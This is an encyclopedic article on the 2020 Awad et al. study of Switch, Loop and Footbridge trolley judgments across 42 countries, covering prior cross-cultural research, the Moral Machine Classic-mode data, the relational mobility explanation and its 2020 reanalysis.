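# The 2020 study of trolley judgments in 42 countries by Awad and colleagues

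## Trolley dilemmas and what was known about culture before 2020

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others. In the best-known case, a runaway vehicle is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers have used such cases since the 1960s to look for the principles behind ordinary moral judgments. Psychologists began studying them in earnest around 2001. They use the term "sacrificial dilemmas" for the wider class of hypothetical choices in which killing or harming one person would save several.

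Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) made the largest cross-cultural comparison of these judgments up to that time in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They analysed 70,000 website visitors' answers to three trolley dilemmas, and reported that the dilemmas' order of acceptability was the same in every country but that countries differed widely in how often people endorsed the sacrifice. Earlier research had suggested both results, with stronger evidence for the first.

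### Three dilemmas and two features

The English philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley dilemma in a 1967 essay, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working to a track where one man is. She compared the driver to a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages by framing and executing an innocent man. Both would sacrifice one life to save five, yet most people accept the driver's choice and recoil from the judge's.

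One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, an old principle of Catholic moral theology. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The driver doesn't need the man on the track to die, but the judge's plan depends on the innocent man's execution. Foot preferred a different explanation, that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to give aid. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible, but the judge would be killing one person to help others.

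Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, gave the problem its name in 1976 and made it harder in *The Trolley Problem* (1985) by replacing the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so on Foot's account he ought to leave the switch alone, but most people think he may turn the trolley. Psychologists now use this case as their standard Switch dilemma and usually compare it with two others from the same literature. In Footbridge, someone must push a large person off a bridge so that his body slows the trolley. In Loop, the bystander again has a switch, but the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the one person stops the trolley from coming round and killing them.

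| Dilemma | What the agent does | Role of the one death | Personal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverts the vehicle onto a separate side track | Side effect | No |
| Loop | Diverts the vehicle onto a side track that leads back to the five | Means, though many people find this hard to decide | No |
| Footbridge | Pushes a large person into the vehicle's path | Means | Yes |

Personal force is harm that the agent does through muscular force on the victim, as in pushing. A death is a means if it saves the others, which can be tested by removing the one person from the story. Without that person, the five still live in Switch but die in Footbridge and Loop, because nothing slows the vehicle. By this test the death in Loop is a means, so the doctrine of double effect should treat Loop like Footbridge. But the agent does the same thing in Loop as in Switch, and the two scenes differ only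 by a stretch of track behind the victim. Thomson thought this extra track could not make a major moral difference. If she was right, that is a problem for the doctrine.

Awad and colleagues observe that many ordinary respondents cannot easily say whether the death in Loop is intended or merely foreseen. People tend to rate the sacrifice in Loop as less acceptable than in Switch and more acceptable than in Footbridge (the Switch–Loop–Footbridge order).

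Loop is also useful to experimenters because Switch and Footbridge differ both in whether the agent uses personal force and in whether the death is a means or a side effect. Comparing only those two cases can't show which feature people care about. Joshua Greene and colleagues studied these features in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009). In their first experiments, the agent pushed the man off the footbridge by hand, pushed him with a pole, or dropped him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch. People objected to the pole about as much as to the hands and minded the trapdoor less, which suggests that force matters and that touch and closeness do not. Further experiments varied force and intention together. Personal force made a sacrifice less acceptable when the death was a means, but made no difference when it was a side effect, for instance when the agent knocked somebody off the bridge while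 running to reach a switch. This interaction suggests that people object to Footbridge because it combines the two features, and a theory that gave each feature its own fixed penalty would not fit these results. Greene's participants were American. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues later repeated the experiments in 45 countries in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*.

### Why a few countries were not enough

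Most trolley research before 2020 relied on Western participants. If Americans, Canadians and Britons all approve of the sacrifice more in Switch than in Footbridge, the reason could be how human minds work or what those countries share, such as a language, a legal tradition and much of their moral education. Agreement among countries with little in common would favour the first explanation.

Marc Hauser, John Mikhail and others had proposed a "universal moral grammar", the idea that people everywhere judge harm by the same unconscious principles, much as all human languages may share an underlying structure. The rival view is that people share little more than some sense of right and wrong, and each culture fills in the rest. Proposed moral universals have tended to hold up less well when researchers studied a wider range of societies. For example, most people judge an accidental harm less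 severely than an intended one, but Awad and colleagues point to small-scale societies where people barely make that distinction.

Differences between two countries are also hard to explain. China and the United States differ in wealth, religion, political system, individualism and much else, any of which might account for a gap between their trolley answers, and data from two countries can't separate these explanations. With data from forty, a researcher can check whether the answers vary with relational ties, say, or income.

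### The order of the three dilemmas

The preference for Switch over Footbridge was already well established. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser and colleagues surveyed people from 120 countries online. About 89% of respondents thought it permissible for a passenger to divert a train from five people to one, and 11% thought it permissible to push a man in front of it. The gap appeared in all six national groups that were large enough to test: Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, the United States and Britain. In *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (2014), Gold, Colman and Pulford objected that this was a narrow set, since even India had adopted many British institutions. Later studies answered much of that objection. The difference is large enough to detect even in small samples, and Awad and colleagues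 counted at least 30 countries where researchers had found it before 2020.

The difference between Switch and Loop is much smaller, and there was less evidence for it. The most diverse data came from *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Two of the 28 were trolley experiments from Hauser's survey. In one, 71% of participants approved of diverting the train and 17% approved of pushing the man. The other isolated the difference between means and side effect by comparing two stories in which the train turns onto a looping track and hits something heavy. When the train hit a heavy object with a man standing in front of it, so that his death was a side effect, 64% approved. When the man himself was the heavy object, so that his death was the means, 53% approved.

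From these data Awad and colleagues drew up their own tally for the 19 countries that had answers to all three dilemmas:

| Switch compared with Loop | Countries | Median participants per dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Switch preferred, statistically significant | 11 | 149 |
| Switch preferred, not significant | 6 | 59 |
| Loop preferred, not significant | 2 | 39 |

The sample sizes in the last column explain most of the results in the table. With 39 people per dilemma, the standard error of the difference between two percentages in this range is about 11 points; with 149 it is between five and six. The smaller samples would often miss a real gap of ten points and would sometimes show it reversed. The two countries with the opposite order are therefore weak evidence against a universal order, though the eight countries without a significant result also fall well short of demonstrating one. Klein's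 team added further noise by splitting the 28 experiments into two batches and giving each laboratory only one. The diverting and pushing stories were in one batch and the looping stories in the other, so each national comparison between Switch and Loop uses participants from different laboratories. The difference between Loop and Footbridge is larger, and it was significant in 16 of the 19 countries.

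### How often people endorse the sacrifice

People in different countries can rank the dilemmas in the same order but still differ in how many would accept the sacrifice. Fewer earlier studies had examined this difference, and their results conflicted.

Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012), in *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas*, had the best samples, with about 1,000 randomly selected people in each of the United States, Russia and China. In Switch, 81% of Americans, 63% of Russians and 52% of Chinese respondents endorsed the sacrifice. But Gold and colleagues pointed out that the survey asked Americans and Russians whether the agent *should* flip the switch, and asked Chinese respondents whether flipping it was *morally permissible*.

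Gold's team had evidence that such wording matters. In their first experiment, at the University of Leicester, participants watched a ball roll across a screen towards photographs of five Ugandan orphans, each of whom would lose a meal if it arrived. They could click to send it towards a single child instead. The decision was real, because the researchers deducted the lost meals from their donation. Of the 45 British participants, 80% clicked, compared with 49% of the 61 Chinese participants. Among other foreign students who were not native English speakers, the figure was 69%, so studying abroad in a second language does not account for the gap.

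In the second experiment, 55 British and 45 Chinese participants responded to hypothetical cases in their own languages. In the standard Switch dilemma, 76% of the British and 64% of the Chinese said they would pull the lever, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for demographic variables. When asked whether pulling the lever would be morally wrong, 45% of the British and 36% of the Chinese said yes, a difference that was not significant and ran in the opposite direction. Gold and colleagues concluded that the two groups differ mainly in what they would do and much less in what they judge to be wrong. This would explain why Adam Moore and colleagues found no difference across 24 scenarios in 2011, when they asked Chinese and American participants how morally acceptable various sacrifices were. Some of the American–Chinese gap in the 2012 survey could also come from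 which question was asked.

Gold's team considered fatalism as an explanation. Their Chinese participants agreed more strongly that events should run their natural course, and some who refused to act cited destiny or said that they had no right to decide. The researchers were cautious because they had asked about fate after the dilemmas, so people may have answered to match the choices they had just made. With only two nationalities, they also could not test fatalism against other explanations.

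Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, compared 327 Russians with 332 people from the United States, Britain and Canada, all of them online volunteers. Each participant rated 30 sacrifices on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). Both groups judged harm to be worse when it was a means to an end, when it came from action rather than omission, and when it involved physical contact. The Western group's ratings were higher overall by a modest 0.38 standard deviations. Part of this gap arose because women gave lower ratings than men in both groups and made up 73% of the Russian sample but 42% of the Western one. An effect of culture remained after the analysis controlled for gender and age.

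Arutyunova and colleagues also reported that the gap existed only among men, who averaged 4.44 in the West and 3.98 in Russia, while the women's averages (3.89 and 3.72) did not differ significantly. Their data don't establish this, because the direct test of whether the gap differs between men and women was not significant (p = 0.14). It is quite possible that women also have a gap, but a smaller one.

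Awad and colleagues wrote that the larger 2012 survey had failed to replicate the difference between Russians and Westerners. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's figures for Switch, where Russians endorsed the sacrifice less often than Americans did, as in Arutyunova's study. The gap was 18 points between samples of about 1,000, which is roughly nine times its standard error. Any failure to replicate would have to be in Loop and Footbridge.

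### The Moral Machine

The field lacked large samples from many countries at once until a website built for another purpose provided them. The Scalable Cooperation group at the MIT Media Lab, under the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, built the Moral Machine to find out what people want self-driving cars to do when a fatal crash is unavoidable. It went online in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Each session had 13 scenarios in which a car's brakes fail and the visitor chooses who dies, for example a woman crossing against the signal or a man crossing with it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) published the main results, based on 2.3 million respondents, in *Nature* as *The Moral Machine experiment*. A World Economic Forum article (2018) put the whole collection at nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries, a count that must include territories. The site also had a Classic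 mode, which showed visitors Switch, Loop and Footbridge in sepia colours instead of the car crashes. The *Nature* paper did not use those answers.

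## The 2017–2019 data and the order found in every country

### How the study worked

Classic mode opened in June 2017, a year after the rest of the Moral Machine, and Awad and colleagues analysed the answers visitors had given by March 2019. Each visitor saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order. For each dilemma, the screen showed two pictures side by side, each showing a decision and its outcome, with a written description and the question "What should the man in blue do?"

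The three descriptions share most of their wording. In each, a man in blue notices an empty boxcar rolling out of control toward five people, fast enough to kill anyone it hits. The Loop text states that the boxcar will hit the one person and stop instead of coming round to kill the five. The Footbridge text adds that the large person, unlike the man in blue, is heavy enough to slow the boxcar, so the man can't save the five by jumping himself.

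Visitors could choose only between acting and doing nothing, so somebody who thought both were permissible still had to pick one. The percentages therefore aren't directly comparable with those from Hauser's survey, which asked whether the act was permissible. The question was also about somebody else's conduct. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) summarises research showing that people tend to find a sacrifice less permissible when they imagine making it themselves, so a question about "you" might have produced lower figures.

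The descriptions were available in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The team checked the translations by having them translated back. In about a third of the countries, including Italy, Poland, Turkey and Vietnam, the main language was not one of the ten. Visitors there had to read a foreign language or rely on the pictures, and this probably favoured the well educated.

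The researchers inferred each visitor's country from their IP address, which shows where they were, not where they grew up. They kept only visitors who had answered all three dilemmas, and only countries with at least 200 such visitors. That left 70,000 people in 42 countries: 24 in Europe, ten in Asia (counting Israel and Turkey), six in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand, and none in Africa. The team posted the data and code publicly on the Open Science Framework.

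### The same order 42 times

When each country counts equally, average endorsement of the sacrifice was 81% in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. All 42 countries showed the same order.

The 2017–2019 data are much better evidence than the earlier tally of 19 countries, two of which had Switch and Loop in the reverse order. The samples are larger, and the same people answered every dilemma, so differences between laboratories can't distort the comparison. If the true gap is nine points, a sample of 200 people estimates it with a standard error of about four points or less, so reversals should be rare. There were none, which suggests that the two earlier reversals were noise.

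The order describes populations, however, and no single visitor could have shown it in full. Someone who gives one of two answers to each dilemma can only sort the three dilemmas into two groups. To see what the averages imply about individuals, imagine a country that matches them exactly, where nobody answers against the order (by accepting Footbridge but refusing Switch, for instance). Its people would divide as follows:

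| Sacrifices endorsed | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Switch, Loop and Footbridge | 51% |
| Switch and Loop | 21% |
| Switch only | 9% |
| None | 19% |

In this imaginary country, 70% of people give the same answer to all three dilemmas, and only 9% answer Switch and Loop differently. If some people answer against the order, fewer than 70% give the same answer to all three, but some of the others have preferences opposite to their country's. We could learn how common such people are from the individual answers, but not from the national percentages.

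### How much the gaps vary between countries

Awad and colleagues also asked whether the gaps between dilemmas are the same size everywhere. They measured each gap with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂

The sampling error of h depends on the number of people and hardly at all on the percentages, which is its advantage over a simple difference in percentage points. For two separate groups of n people, the standard error is about √(2/n), or 0.10 for groups of 200 and 0.02 for groups of 5,000. The standard error is usually smaller when the same people answer both questions.

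The researchers then drew funnel plots, which showed each country's sample size and the size of its gap. If the true gap were the same everywhere, countries with small samples would scatter widely by chance, while countries with large samples would cluster around one value. The gap between Switch and Loop followed this pattern, and the researchers concluded that it might be fairly uniform across the world.

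The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied from country to country, and it varied more among countries with larger samples. Sampling error can't explain this pattern, because sampling error shrinks as samples grow. Awad's team inferred that culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge. Another possibility is that the website attracted different kinds of people in different countries.

There is a discrepancy in the published effect sizes. The article puts the Switch–Loop gap at about 0.10 and describes the Loop–Footbridge gap as twice as large. The average endorsement rates give higher values:

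- **Switch and Loop:** 2·arcsin√0.81 − 2·arcsin√0.72 = 2.240 − 2.026 ≈ 0.21
- **Loop and Footbridge:** 2·arcsin√0.72 − 2·arcsin√0.51 = 2.026 − 1.591 ≈ 0.44

Figures for Germany and China also give a larger gap between Switch and Footbridge than the published values do. On the published values, that gap should be about 0.30, the sum of the Switch–Loop and Loop–Footbridge gaps. According to the Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020), endorsement in Germany was 82% in Switch and 49% in Footbridge, and in China 58% and 32%. Those percentages give an h of 0.71 for Germany and 0.53 for China. The article's main text doesn't explain why the published values are smaller. The discrepancy doesn't affect the order of the dilemmas, and the Loop–Footbridge gap is about twice the Switch–Loop gap on either set of figures.

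### Differences within Asia and within the West

Earlier studies had suggested that people in Eastern countries endorse the sacrifice less often than people in Western ones. Awad and colleagues found the same difference, but they also found that earlier comparisons had exaggerated it, because most were between the United States and either China or Japan. The United States has one of the highest rates of endorsement among Western countries, while China and Japan have some of the lowest among Asian countries.

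Endorsement of Footbridge shows how much the choice matters. The Irish Times' *Would you kill one person to save five?* gives the figures for the United States and Ireland, and the Max Planck Society gives those for Vietnam, Germany and China.

| Country | Would push the man | Gap to China |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 66% | 34 points |
| United States | 61% | 29 points |
| Ireland | 56% | 24 points |
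| Average of 42 countries | 51% | 19 points |
| Germany | 49% | 17 points |
| China | 32% | – |

The gap between China and the United States is 29 points, and the gap between China and Germany is 17, but the largest gap in the table is between two Asian neighbours. When Awad and colleagues ranked the ten Asian countries by average endorsement across the three dilemmas, Vietnam came first, followed by Israel, Turkey, India, Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. "East" and "West" are therefore poor categories for these data, although the four lowest places in Asia belong to East Asian countries with much shared history, and Hong Kong is just above them.

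### Who answered

After the three dilemmas, visitors could fill in a survey about themselves, and about 20,000 did. Of these, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college; 36% were young, college-educated men. On scales from 0 to 100, the average respondent scored 37 for conservatism and 25 for religiosity. These figures are only a rough guide to the other 50,000 visitors, who chose not to answer.

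Awad and colleagues call the sample "by no means ideal" and accept that it does not represent the countries' populations. But they say that it is more diverse than the usual sample of university students, and that to their knowledge nobody had tried to collect moral preferences from nationally representative samples in 42 countries.

The skewed sample is a bigger problem for the endorsement rates than for the order. Half of the visitors would push the man off the footbridge, whereas 11% of Hauser's respondents and 17% of those in *Many Labs 2* approved of doing so. Part of the difference may be generational. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, found that younger people accept such sacrifices more than older people do. This could be because people grow stricter with age or because recent generations are more permissive.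 The researchers therefore asked a panel to judge the same dilemmas again after eight years, and found no overall change. They also compared samples of the same age from different years, and the more recent one was more accepting. Both results favour the generational explanation.

Awad's team cite this research as showing that about 45 to 60% of people born after 1990 accept the sacrifice in Footbridge-type dilemmas, close to their own figure of 51%. They add that other characteristics of their sample could also explain the high figure. The forced choice between two pictures may also have contributed.

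Self-selection could create the shared order only if people who did not visit the website would have ranked the dilemmas differently. Awad and colleagues note some evidence against this, which is that respondents in the United States, Russia and China also preferred Switch to Loop in the randomly sampled 2012 survey. Comparisons of endorsement rates between countries are less reliable because, for example, Vietnamese visitors who could follow the dilemmas in a foreign language may differ from other Vietnamese people more than American visitors differ from other Americans.

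### What happens when one person answers all three

People's answers to one trolley dilemma can depend on which dilemma they have just seen. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello. In that experiment, 94% of participants accepted the sacrifice in Switch when it came first, but only 78% did when it came after Footbridge. Acceptance of Footbridge was about the same in either position (46% and 48%).

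Wiegmann's team found a stronger effect with 50 participants in Göttingen, who rated five versions of the dilemma in which one death would save three people. Half started with pushing a man off a bridge and finished with the standard switch case, and the other half rated the cases in reverse order. Of the participants who rated the switch first, 32% rejected it, compared with 68% of those who rated it last. Ratings of the push were identical in both orders. Three of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push ended by accepting the switch, while 11 of the 17 who began by accepting the switch ended by rejecting the push.

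So disapproval carries over to the next dilemma more readily than approval does. Wiegmann and his co-authors tentatively suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition. Someone who refuses to push the man may settle on a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and then apply it to the switch. Expertise doesn't seem to protect against these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) cite their earlier finding that the order of scenarios swayed professional philosophers at least as much as other people.

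Awad's team randomised the order of the scenarios, so Footbridge came before Switch in about half of the sessions. In those sessions, carry-over from Footbridge would have lowered endorsement of Switch and left endorsement of Footbridge roughly unchanged. That would have narrowed the gap between them, so carry-over can't be the reason for the gap.

Judgments of Loop are more vulnerable to the influence of other dilemmas. In *Putting the Trolley in Order* (2011), Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues found that more participants accepted the sacrifice in Loop after seeing Switch than after seeing a case where a button moves a bystander into the trolley's path. If many visitors to the Moral Machine simply repeated the answer they had just given, acceptance of Loop would fall between acceptance of Switch and Footbridge even if nobody had a distinct view of it. *Many Labs 2* is evidence against this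 explanation, because Loop also came between the other two dilemmas there, although a different group of participants judged it. The Moral Machine data allow a direct check, because about a third of visitors, or some 23,000 people, should have seen Loop first.

Carry-over could also spread a cultural difference from one dilemma to another. Suppose German and Chinese visitors disagreed only about pushing, where the gap between them is 17 points. Some of the additional Chinese refusals would carry over to Switch, but only in the half of sessions where Footbridge came earlier. This would lower the Chinese figure for Switch by at most eight or nine points. The actual gap in Switch is 24 points, so most of it must have another source.

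### From a shared order to shared cognition

Awad and colleagues conclude that "basic cognitive processes" explain the order better than cultural norms do. The argument holds only if the relevant norms differ between cultures and if the 42 samples had little in common apart from human psychology.

The visitors had a good deal in common. Most were probably young, educated and familiar with the international internet, and all of them had chosen to visit a website about moral dilemmas. Many may already have known the trolley problem. Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the "Trolley Problem"* (2016), published seven months before Classic mode opened, listed meme culture among the fields that the problem had influenced. The problem also featured in an episode of the American television comedy *The Good Place*, and Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, calls it a "runaway meme". People who had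 seen the standard cases before could have learned which answers are usual.

Familiarity does not explain the whole order well. The gap between Switch and Footbridge was far larger in Hauser's 2007 survey, when the puzzle was less famous. Loop is also much less well known than the other two cases, so few visitors are likely to have learned a standard answer to it. Familiarity may have had more influence on how many people endorsed each sacrifice than on the order.

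A harder problem for the argument is that some norms may be universal. As Awad and colleagues point out, every culture prohibits at least some forms of homicide. Every society also has practical reasons to condemn people who attack others with their hands, and children everywhere could learn a stricter rule against pushing someone to his death than against diverting a vehicle. That rule would produce the same gap between Loop and Footbridge in every country without any innate moral principle. It would explain the gap between Switch and Loop less well, because the man in blue does the same thing in both. That smaller and more uniform gap is therefore better evidence for a shared way of thinking about harm, provided that it still appears when people see only one dilemma.

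Even then, the data would not show which cognitive process is responsible. Visitors may have objected to using the one person's death as a means, but they may also have found the looping track harder to follow and been less sure that the plan would work. Footbridge differs from Loop in personal force, in where the victim stands, and in how the text describes his body. Experiments like Greene's, which change one or two features at a time, can better separate these possibilities than a comparison of the three classic cases, however many countries it covers.

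## Relational mobility as the explanation, and the 2020 reanalysis

In the study, 61% of American visitors and 32% of Chinese visitors would push the man, a difference that a shared way of thinking about harm can't explain. Awad and colleagues looked to relational mobility for an explanation. Relational mobility is how freely people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. When it is low, people tend to keep the friends and partners that circumstances gave them, but as it rises, they and their friends and partners all have more choice.

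### How relational mobility is measured

The country scores came from Thomson, Yuki and colleagues (2018), in *Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries*. Between 2014 and 2016, they recruited 16,939 people in 39 societies through Facebook advertisements and asked them to rate 12 statements on a six-point scale. Some statements are about opportunities to meet people, and others are about the freedom to choose and leave them. One example, given in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, is "They have many chances to get to know other people".

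"They" are the respondent's friends, colleagues and neighbours. An outgoing person might make friends easily anywhere, so the researchers asked people to describe those around them instead of themselves. According to the paper's *Supplementary Information*, 86% of respondents were women, but gender explained only 0.04% of the variation in scores, possibly because respondents were describing other people.

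Thomson's team adjusted the scores for habits such as agreeing with every statement, and set Portugal at zero. Mexico scored highest (0.36) and Japan lowest (−0.41). Western Europe and the Americas were generally high, while East Asia, the Middle East and North Africa were low. Only about 9% of the variation was between societies, because individuals within each society disagreed a good deal. But averaging several hundred answers produced very reliable society means (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Some outside evidence also supported the scores, since people in high-scoring societies moved home more often and were more accepting of divorce.

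### From replaceable friends to trolley answers

Awad and colleagues' explanation has three steps:

1. Where friends and partners are hard to replace, alienating them costs more.
2. Endorsing a sacrifice makes a person look less trustworthy.
3. People in societies with low relational mobility therefore express that view less often, or even hold it less often.

The last step has to cover what people privately think, because visitors to the Moral Machine answered by clicking on pictures on a website, and their friends would not normally see the answers. Fear of disapproval could explain those answers only if it had already shaped people's opinions. Awad's team suggest that it might, by making some ideas morally "unthinkable".

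The main evidence for the second step comes from Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. They showed American participants the answers that two other people had supposedly given to Footbridge. One approved of the push because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other rejected it because killing is wrong. Participants rated the person who rejected it more than one standard deviation higher on both morality and trustworthiness.

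They also trusted that person with more money. In a trust game, an investor passes some of a small sum to a partner, the experimenter multiplies the amount passed, and the partner decides how much to return. In the version with real payments, each of the 144 participants was paired with only one partner. They passed 59% of their money to a partner who had rejected the push and 40% to one who had approved of it.

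Everett and his co-authors then replaced the push with a trapdoor, to check whether participants simply disliked people who would assault somebody. The preference shrank but did not disappear. In a hypothetical game, 101 participants offered 67% to the partner who rejected the sacrifice and 56% to the one who accepted it. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2017 study by Bostyn and Roets as a successful replication of the main finding.

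*People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports that people who reject the trapdoor sacrifice seem more trustworthy than those who accept it, but are not actually more trustworthy. The explanation doesn't require the impression to be correct, because a bad reputation harms people whether or not they deserve it. More important for the explanation, endorsing a sacrifice can also make a good impression. In *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, participants associated rejection with warmth and endorsement with competence.

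The effect of a choice on someone's reputation also depends on who is judging. In Everett's Footbridge experiments, participants who would push the man showed little or no preference for the partner who wouldn't. Such participants made up under 30% of these samples but about half of Moral Machine visitors. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, later found a stronger pattern, with people trusting whoever shared their view. If that is how reputations work, socially cautious people should lean towards the local majority. The majority favours the sacrifice in Switch even in China, so low relational mobility might then *raise* endorsement of the sacrifice.

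Awad and colleagues acknowledged two weak points in their argument. The explanation depends on the bad impression also existing where relational mobility is low, but researchers had shown it only in Western societies, where relational mobility is high. One could also predict the opposite result, because when people can choose their companions freely, they have to compete to be chosen, which could make it more important to look trustworthy.

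*Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* uses evolutionary theory to develop the opposite prediction, that freer choice of partners should make people more helpful and cooperative because unhelpful people get left out. Thomson and colleagues had found some behaviour of this kind, since people in societies with high relational mobility were more willing to support a close friend in a crisis. But *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* tested the idea more widely and found no positive link between relational mobility and reciprocity, general trust, collective action or moral judgments.

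Reasonable theories predicted both a positive and a negative link, so finding a positive one only modestly supports the signalling explanation. A direct test would be to ask people in a country like Japan how much they would trust someone who approved of the push.

### The correlations

Relational mobility scores exist for 24 of the 42 countries. Awad and colleagues reported correlations with 21 degrees of freedom, so they used 23 countries. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

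| Dilemma | All 23 countries | Asian countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.67 (0.36 to 0.85) | 0.95 (0.59 to 0.99) |
| Loop | 0.56 (0.20 to 0.79) | 0.83 (0.05 to 0.98) |
| Footbridge | 0.64 (0.32 to 0.83) | 0.93 (0.50 to 0.99) |

A correlation of 0.67 means that relational mobility can account statistically for about 45% of the variation between countries in judgments of Switch (0.67² ≈ 0.45). The association remained when the researchers controlled for individualism, gross domestic product and religiosity.

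Those controls leave other explanations open, because relational mobility is correlated with many other differences between societies. Thomson's team found that it correlated at 0.65 with loose social norms and at −0.51 with the belief that fate controls events, and neither was among the three controls. Gold and colleagues had already suggested fatalism as a reason Chinese participants were less willing to act in Switch. Fatalism could therefore explain the association between relational mobility and trolley judgments, and with 23 countries it would be hard to separate the two explanations.

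Awad and colleagues observed that Asian countries produced most of the association. The others cluster together, with high relational mobility and high endorsement. The correlations within Asia look spectacular, but the width of their intervals reveals how few countries they rest on. The usual formula for the interval around a correlation r from n cases, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, is:

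tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

The function artanh stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so the error is about the same size for any correlation, and tanh converts the result back. For the Loop correlation of 0.83, artanh r is 1.188. If n is 6, the margin is 1.96/√3 = 1.132, so the limits are 0.056 and 2.320, which convert back to 0.06 and 0.98. That matches the published interval of 0.05 to 0.98, apart from rounding. Seven countries would give 0.21 to 0.97, and five would give −0.20 to 0.99, so the Asian correlations must come from six countries.

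With six countries, the Loop result is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one. The Switch and Footbridge results are firmer, but one unusual country could still change them considerably. Seven Asian societies have both a relational mobility score and enough Moral Machine visitors, so the analysis seems to have left one out.

| Society | Relational mobility | Rank in endorsing sacrifice, among these seven |
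|---|---|---|
| Israel | 0.09 | 1 |
| South Korea | −0.01 | 5 |
| Turkey | −0.06 | 2 |
| Singapore | −0.14 | 3 |
| Taiwan | −0.29 | 7 |
| Hong Kong | −0.34 | 4 |
| Japan | −0.41 | 6 |

South Korea fits the pattern worst, with the second-highest relational mobility but only the fifth-highest endorsement. The rank correlation is 0.64 for all seven societies and 0.83 without South Korea.

The correlation leaves out Vietnam, India and China because they have no relational mobility scores. (Thomson's team dropped India after receiving only 68 usable responses.) Vietnam has the highest endorsement in Asia and China the lowest, so these two countries would have tested the correlation best. Hungary fits the correlation poorly because its relational mobility (−0.39) is nearly as low as Japan's, yet it ranks third of the 24 European countries in endorsing the sacrifices.

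### Galton's problem

In June 2020, five months after the article appeared, the same journal published a letter by Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, *Revised analysis shows relational mobility predicts sacrificial behavior in Footbridge*. They objected mainly that the original analysis had treated countries as independent cases.

Countries that share ancestry or borders also share customs, so they are not independent tests of a theory. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Taiwan and Hong Kong, for example, might have inherited both low relational mobility and a reluctance to sacrifice from the same older Chinese culture, even if neither trait affects the other. Treating them as two cases would then count the same coincidence twice. The 24 countries also include five English-speaking ones with closely connected histories: Australia, Britain,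 Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

If the 23 countries carried only as much information as ten independent ones, a number chosen for illustration, the interval for Switch under Fisher's formula would widen from 0.36–0.85 to 0.07–0.91, and the interval for Loop would include zero. Thomson's team had anticipated this lack of independence and grouped societies into regions in their main model.

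The letter also objected that the relational mobility scores contain measurement error, because they are estimates from samples. This was probably the less important of the two objections. Random error in a score usually makes its correlations look weaker than they are, and the society means were so reliable that this weakening would be tiny.

### The new model

Claessens and his co-authors ran a Bayesian multilevel logistic regression on visitors' individual decisions. A simplified version of the model is:

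log-odds of choosing the sacrifice = a + b × relational mobility + person + country

Each dilemma has its own values of a and b, so relational mobility can matter in one and not in another. The person term accounts for some people endorsing sacrifices more readily than others in all three dilemmas. The country term does the same for countries, and the researchers allowed it to be similar for countries that are close together or speak related languages. If endorsement is low throughout East Asia, the model can attribute this to something the region shares instead of counting each country as independent evidence about relational mobility.

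The analysis differed from the original in several other ways:

| | January article | June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Country percentages | Individual decisions |
| Countries with fewer than 200 visitors | Excluded | Included |
| Related countries | Treated as independent | Allowed to resemble each other |
| Relational mobility scores | Treated as exact | Treated as uncertain |

The link between relational mobility and endorsement survived in Footbridge and vanished in Switch and Loop.

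Including the smaller samples may have mattered as much as the correction for shared history. Fifteen societies with a relational mobility score fell short of the 200-visitor threshold. Seven of them are Arab (Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, the Palestinian Territories and Tunisia), and all seven score low on relational mobility. Data from any of the seven that had visitors could help show whether low relational mobility goes with low endorsement outside East Asia, which the original data could hardly test.

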